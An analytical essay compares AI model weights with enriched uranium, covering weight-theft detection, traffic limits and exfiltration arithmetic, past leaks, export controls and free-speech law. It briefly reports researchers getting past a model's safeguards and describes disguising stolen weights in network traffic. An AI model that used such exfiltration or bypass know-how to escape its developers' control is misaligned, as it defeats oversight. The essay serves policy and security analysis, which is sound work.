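Suppose a plant starts the year with 1,000 kilograms of uranium-235, receives 500, ships 480 and finds 1,015 at the end. It should have 1,020, so 5 kilograms are missing. The gap may come from imprecise instruments or uranium stuck inside pipes rather than theft, so inspectors compare it with the measurement error they expect. If that error has a standard deviation of 2 kilograms, chance alone would produce a shortfall this large only about once in 160 checks, and they would investigate. The IAEA's benchmark for highly enriched uranium is 25 kilograms of uranium-235,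 roughly the amount at which it can't rule out that someone could make a bomb.

Accountancy is far from perfect. Measurement errors grow with the amount a plant handles, so a very large plant could lose enough uranium for a bomb without the loss being clear from its records. In 1965 American officials found that a fuel plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania, could not account for roughly 100 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Although investigators never settled where all of it had gone, they did know it was missing.

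If a developer has ten authorised copies of a weights file and a thief makes another, the developer still has ten, so counting them will not reveal the theft. To detect it, the developer needs a record of the copying, such as a log of who read the file or how much data left the network. If the thief avoided or altered those records, the theft may go undetected.

| | Enriched uranium | Weights file |
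|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Each kilogram takes new separative work | Another copy takes only storage space |
| Detection | Weak radiation, which shielding can hide | Nothing to detect except the act of copying or signs of use |
| Counting | A theft reduces the owner's stock | A theft leaves the owner's stock unchanged |
| Seizure | The holder no longer has it | The holder may have another copy |
| Recall | A state can buy back a known stock or dilute it | Nobody can confirm that every holder has deleted it |

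*Beyond the Binary* notes that nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. Governments have, however, recalled uranium on a large scale. In 1994 the United States flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium out of Kazakhstan, which had inherited it from the Soviet Union. Between 1993 and 2013 Russia diluted 500 tonnes from its weapons programme and sold it as reactor fuel.

### The advantage before a leak

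Before a leak, the developer has one thing in its favour, which is that it knows where the file should be. A popular model may be running as thousands of loaded copies, but they are all in data centres that belong to the developer or its cloud suppliers. The file is also big, so a limit on outgoing traffic, as Brundage recommends, can make stealing it slow:

time to copy = file size ÷ transfer rate

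Kimi K3's weights file is 1.56 terabytes, or about 12.5 trillion bits. A thief could copy it in three and a half hours at a billion bits a second. Copying it would take two weeks at ten million bits a second and nearly five months at one million, which would give the defenders much longer to notice.

The limit can't be lower than the traffic the service needs. In OpenZeka's test, one machine running K3 generated about 156 million tokens a day, or about 0.6 gigabytes of text at four bytes per token. At that rate, one machine would take nearly seven years to output as much data as the weights file contains, but a company with a thousand such machines would take two and a half days. A thief who could disguise the file as 1% of that company's traffic would need about eight months to send it out. Companies that also send images and video have far more traffic to hide a file in.

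Research on detecting the theft of weights includes ways to find weights hidden in a model's replies. One idea is to rerun a sample of requests on a trusted machine and check whether the model would plausibly have written the same text. Such checks make theft over the network slower or riskier, but they don't stop an employee from copying the weights onto a portable drive, which can hold two terabytes and fit in a pocket. Thieves can also compress the weights before taking them, if they accept some loss of quality.

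### The LLaMA leak

The best-known leak of model weights began with people who had permission to download them. On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with between 7 and 65 billion weights. Researchers could apply for the files under a licence that ruled out commercial use. On 3 March someone posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board.

The link was to a torrent, a way of sharing files in which people who have downloaded part of a file pass it on to others. Meta therefore had no central server to shut down. It asked websites to remove copies of the weights and tools for downloading them. Some did, but the torrent continued to circulate.

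Running the models became easier too. At 16 bits per weight, the largest took up 130 gigabytes and the smallest 14. A week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a free program that could run a compressed version on a laptop. Hobbyists and university groups adapted the models for conversation and other tasks, and shared the results.

In July Meta published LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download, and let most companies use it commercially. The leak therefore gave the public a capable Meta model about four and a half months early, unless it also influenced Meta's decision to publish. Some people had predicted a flood of personalised spam and phishing, and in June two US senators wrote to Meta about the risk of misuse. Nobody seems to have tied a major attack to the leaked files. This is weak evidence about what a leak would do today, because LLaMA was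 much less capable than current models and criminals could already use ChatGPT.

### Later leaks and thefts

In January 2024 a compressed version of an older model from the French developer Mistral appeared online. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an employee at one of its early customers had leaked it. Mensch said the copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that helps a developer recognise its own model. A watermark may discourage other customers from leaking a model, but it can't bring back a copy that has already leaked.

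In a more recent case, Fireworks AI, which runs and trains models for more than 10,000 customers, discovered on 6 October 2026 that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports a second intrusion through an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines. Attackers broke into the provider on 23 October and reached those machines the next day.

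Fireworks at first saw no sign that anyone had accessed customers' models, but on 9 November it disclosed that the intruders had accessed fragments of datasets and some model weights belonging to a few customers. *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) describes the weights as incomplete, while *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) calls them unfinished, so it is unclear whether the intruders reached parts of files or models still in training. Neither report says that anyone published the weights.

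If only parts of the weight files were stolen, comparing them with uranium is a poor way to judge the loss. A thief can add half a kilogram of enriched uranium to material from elsewhere, but half of a model's layers will usually produce nonsense without the other half, which has to come from the same model.

The attackers apparently had little interest in weights. Fireworks linked the intrusions to "LLMjacking", in which criminals steal access to AI services and resell it while the victim pays for the computing. Greig cites Google investigators who found fraudulent charges at some organisations of more than $100,000 in a day and up to $1 million in total. These criminals wanted models already running on someone else's chips, because with weights alone they would have had to rent the chips themselves.

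Other thieves have targeted the technology used to train models. The Justice Department announced the conviction of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, for economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The files he stole concerned the chips, software and data centres that Google uses for AI, so his theft was closer to A. Q. Khan's copying of centrifuge designs than to a theft of enriched uranium.

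As of early December 2026, no leading developer appears to have confirmed that the weights of its best closed model were stolen. This is only mildly reassuring, because a spy agency that copied the weights would have good reason to keep quiet, and the developer might never find out.

### The American rule on closed weights

The US government briefly treated some weights as goods that need an export licence. A January 2025 rule added them to the export control list under a new category, ECCN 4E091. It covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, except those less advanced than the best open-weight model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* stresses that the rule also exempted all published weights, which left most open-source development outside it. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025.

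Controlling the most advanced closed weights fits the comparison with uranium well. The government would have regulated the product of an expensive process and set the threshold by how much processing had gone into it. Nuclear rules similarly classify uranium as highly enriched when it contains at least 20% uranium-235.

A laboratory can measure the enrichment of a uranium sample, but nobody can determine training compute from a weights file, so regulators would have depended on the developer's own records. The compute threshold also became outdated quickly, whereas the 20% threshold for uranium has not needed revision. According to Kaplan's figures, the rule would have missed most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier.

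The rule's exemption for published weights has no counterpart in uranium control. The law would still regulate enriched uranium if a company gave it away to many people. Even bomb designs get stricter treatment. In the *Progressive* case, the government tried to block an article that its author had compiled from public sources and interviews. Exempting published weights amounted to accepting that controlling a file is impractical once anyone can download it.

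### Access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The next American control applied to models that only Anthropic and its suppliers were supposed to possess. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a few trusted organisations for defensive security work. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to export either model.

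The letter counted access by a foreign national as an export, even if the person was in the United States or worked for Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable's safeguards and made it identify software flaws. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, described the bypass as enabling a cyber weapon to operate. Anthropic replied that less capable models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in that conclusion, but others can test the models it named.

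Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and promised the government earlier access to some future models for testing. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos again. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the 30 June letter that ended the licence requirement for both models after 18 days. Fable returned for users worldwide on 1 July.

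It is doubtful that the Commerce Department had the power to do this. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers weights the best fit for export law because they are the actual technology. But when a company runs a model for its customers, the weights never leave its servers, so a control on weights alone would have applied to Anthropic's foreign employees but to almost none of its users.

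Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines how the government might apply export regulations to foreign users. The regulations treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. Giving a foreigner the weights would probably count as a release, but sending them a model's reply probably would not, because the user sees neither the weights nor the code, and regulators have long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

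The government could answer that users might distil the model from its replies. The essay's counter-argument is an analogy with object code, the form of a program that computers run. An expert can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, yet the regulations do not count showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

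A hosted model is like a nuclear power station that sells electricity abroad. Customers can benefit a great deal without receiving the uranium or, in the model's case, the weights. Just Security points out that a model's outputs remain a security problem whatever happens to its weights. Export rules deal with separate transfers of fixed information between known parties, whereas a hosted model generates new text for anyone with an account.

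The directive showed how much control a developer has while it keeps the weights private. One letter made both models unavailable worldwide within hours. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, everyone who had downloaded them by 12 June could have kept using the models.

But similar abilities were already spreading. Within days of the directive, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which anyone could download. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argues that an export control works only on something that exists in one place, and that it can provide time but not safety. Its evidence includes a simulated cyber attack that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed in two of ten attempts and the earlier Mythos Preview in three, a difference that could easily be due to chance with so few attempts.

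*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) takes the reversal as a sign that the government could not sustain a restriction while others offered comparable models. The reversal is weak evidence for this, because Anthropic had by then added the safeguards the government wanted.

### China's draft and the point of publication

China has released many of the strongest open-weight models. In a July speech cited by Webster (2026) in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source and for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster concluded in August that China had not yet decided how to balance the two goals.

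In October the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne reported that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. It also doesn't cover access through websites and apps, which the American directive had tried to restrict.

| Measure | Closed weights | Access to a hosted model | Published weights |
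|---|---|---|---|
| US rule, January 2025 (rescinded) | Licence for the most advanced | Not covered | Exempt |
| US directive, June 2026 (lifted) | Licence for two named models | Licence for foreign nationals | Neither model was published |
| Chinese draft, October 2026 | Controls on restricted models | Not covered | Exempt if already public |

The 2025 American rule and the Chinese draft both treat model weights as public information once they are published. Before then, a government can treat weights much as it treats enriched uranium, with a known holder and a licence that it can refuse if necessary. A developer in the United States could therefore have removed a model from the American rule's controls by publishing its weights, which is odd if the rule was meant to keep the model from particular countries.

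Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The decision to publish is an obvious candidate, because one company still holds the file at that point. Another is the supply of chips, because using even a free model at large scale takes thousands of them.

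Requiring a licence to publish would have drawbacks. Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads them, which would destroy the openness that makes such models useful. The controls would also do little about misuse within the United States. They would be easiest to justify for a model with a specific dangerous ability that no available open-weight model has.

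### Whether publishing weights is speech

In the United States, such a licence would also raise a free speech question under the First Amendment that does not arise with uranium. Courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before publishing.

The leading cases are about computer code. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department refused permission to publish it. A federal appeals court sided with Bernstein because programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled. But in 2000 another appeals court reached a similar conclusion about encryption code in *Junger v. Daley*.

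Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that these decisions do not cover weights. A programmer can read source code, but even an expert learns almost nothing from reading billions of numbers. People distribute weights mainly so that machines can run them. Researchers may learn something about how a model works by studying its weights, but people can also learn how a padlock works by taking it apart, and handing over a padlock is not speech. Rozenshtein allows for exceptions, such as publishing weights to protest regulation.

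This reasoning supports the comparison with uranium, since it treats what weights do as more important than what they communicate. But it could complicate export control, because Rozenshtein likens weights to object code, which the export regulations exclude from their definition of a release to foreigners inside the United States. A company could cite that similarity to argue that it may show weights to its foreign staff there without a licence, though sending weights abroad would be a separate matter.

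Even if courts decided that weights are speech, governments could still regulate them. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a court held that the First Amendment covered the source code of a program for defeating copy protection on DVDs. The court still upheld an order against distributing the program, because the order targeted what the program did.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, calls weights "crystallized intelligence" and considers their legal status unclear. Vagle recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections, whatever the courts eventually decide. In other areas of American law, such protections typically include a short deadline for officials to decide and quick review by a judge.

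Another reason a short deadline suits weights is that open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, so a six-month review could use up most of the time in which a model is worth restricting. A reason to still allow time for testing is that officials can approve a delayed release later but cannot get the copies back after a mistaken approval.
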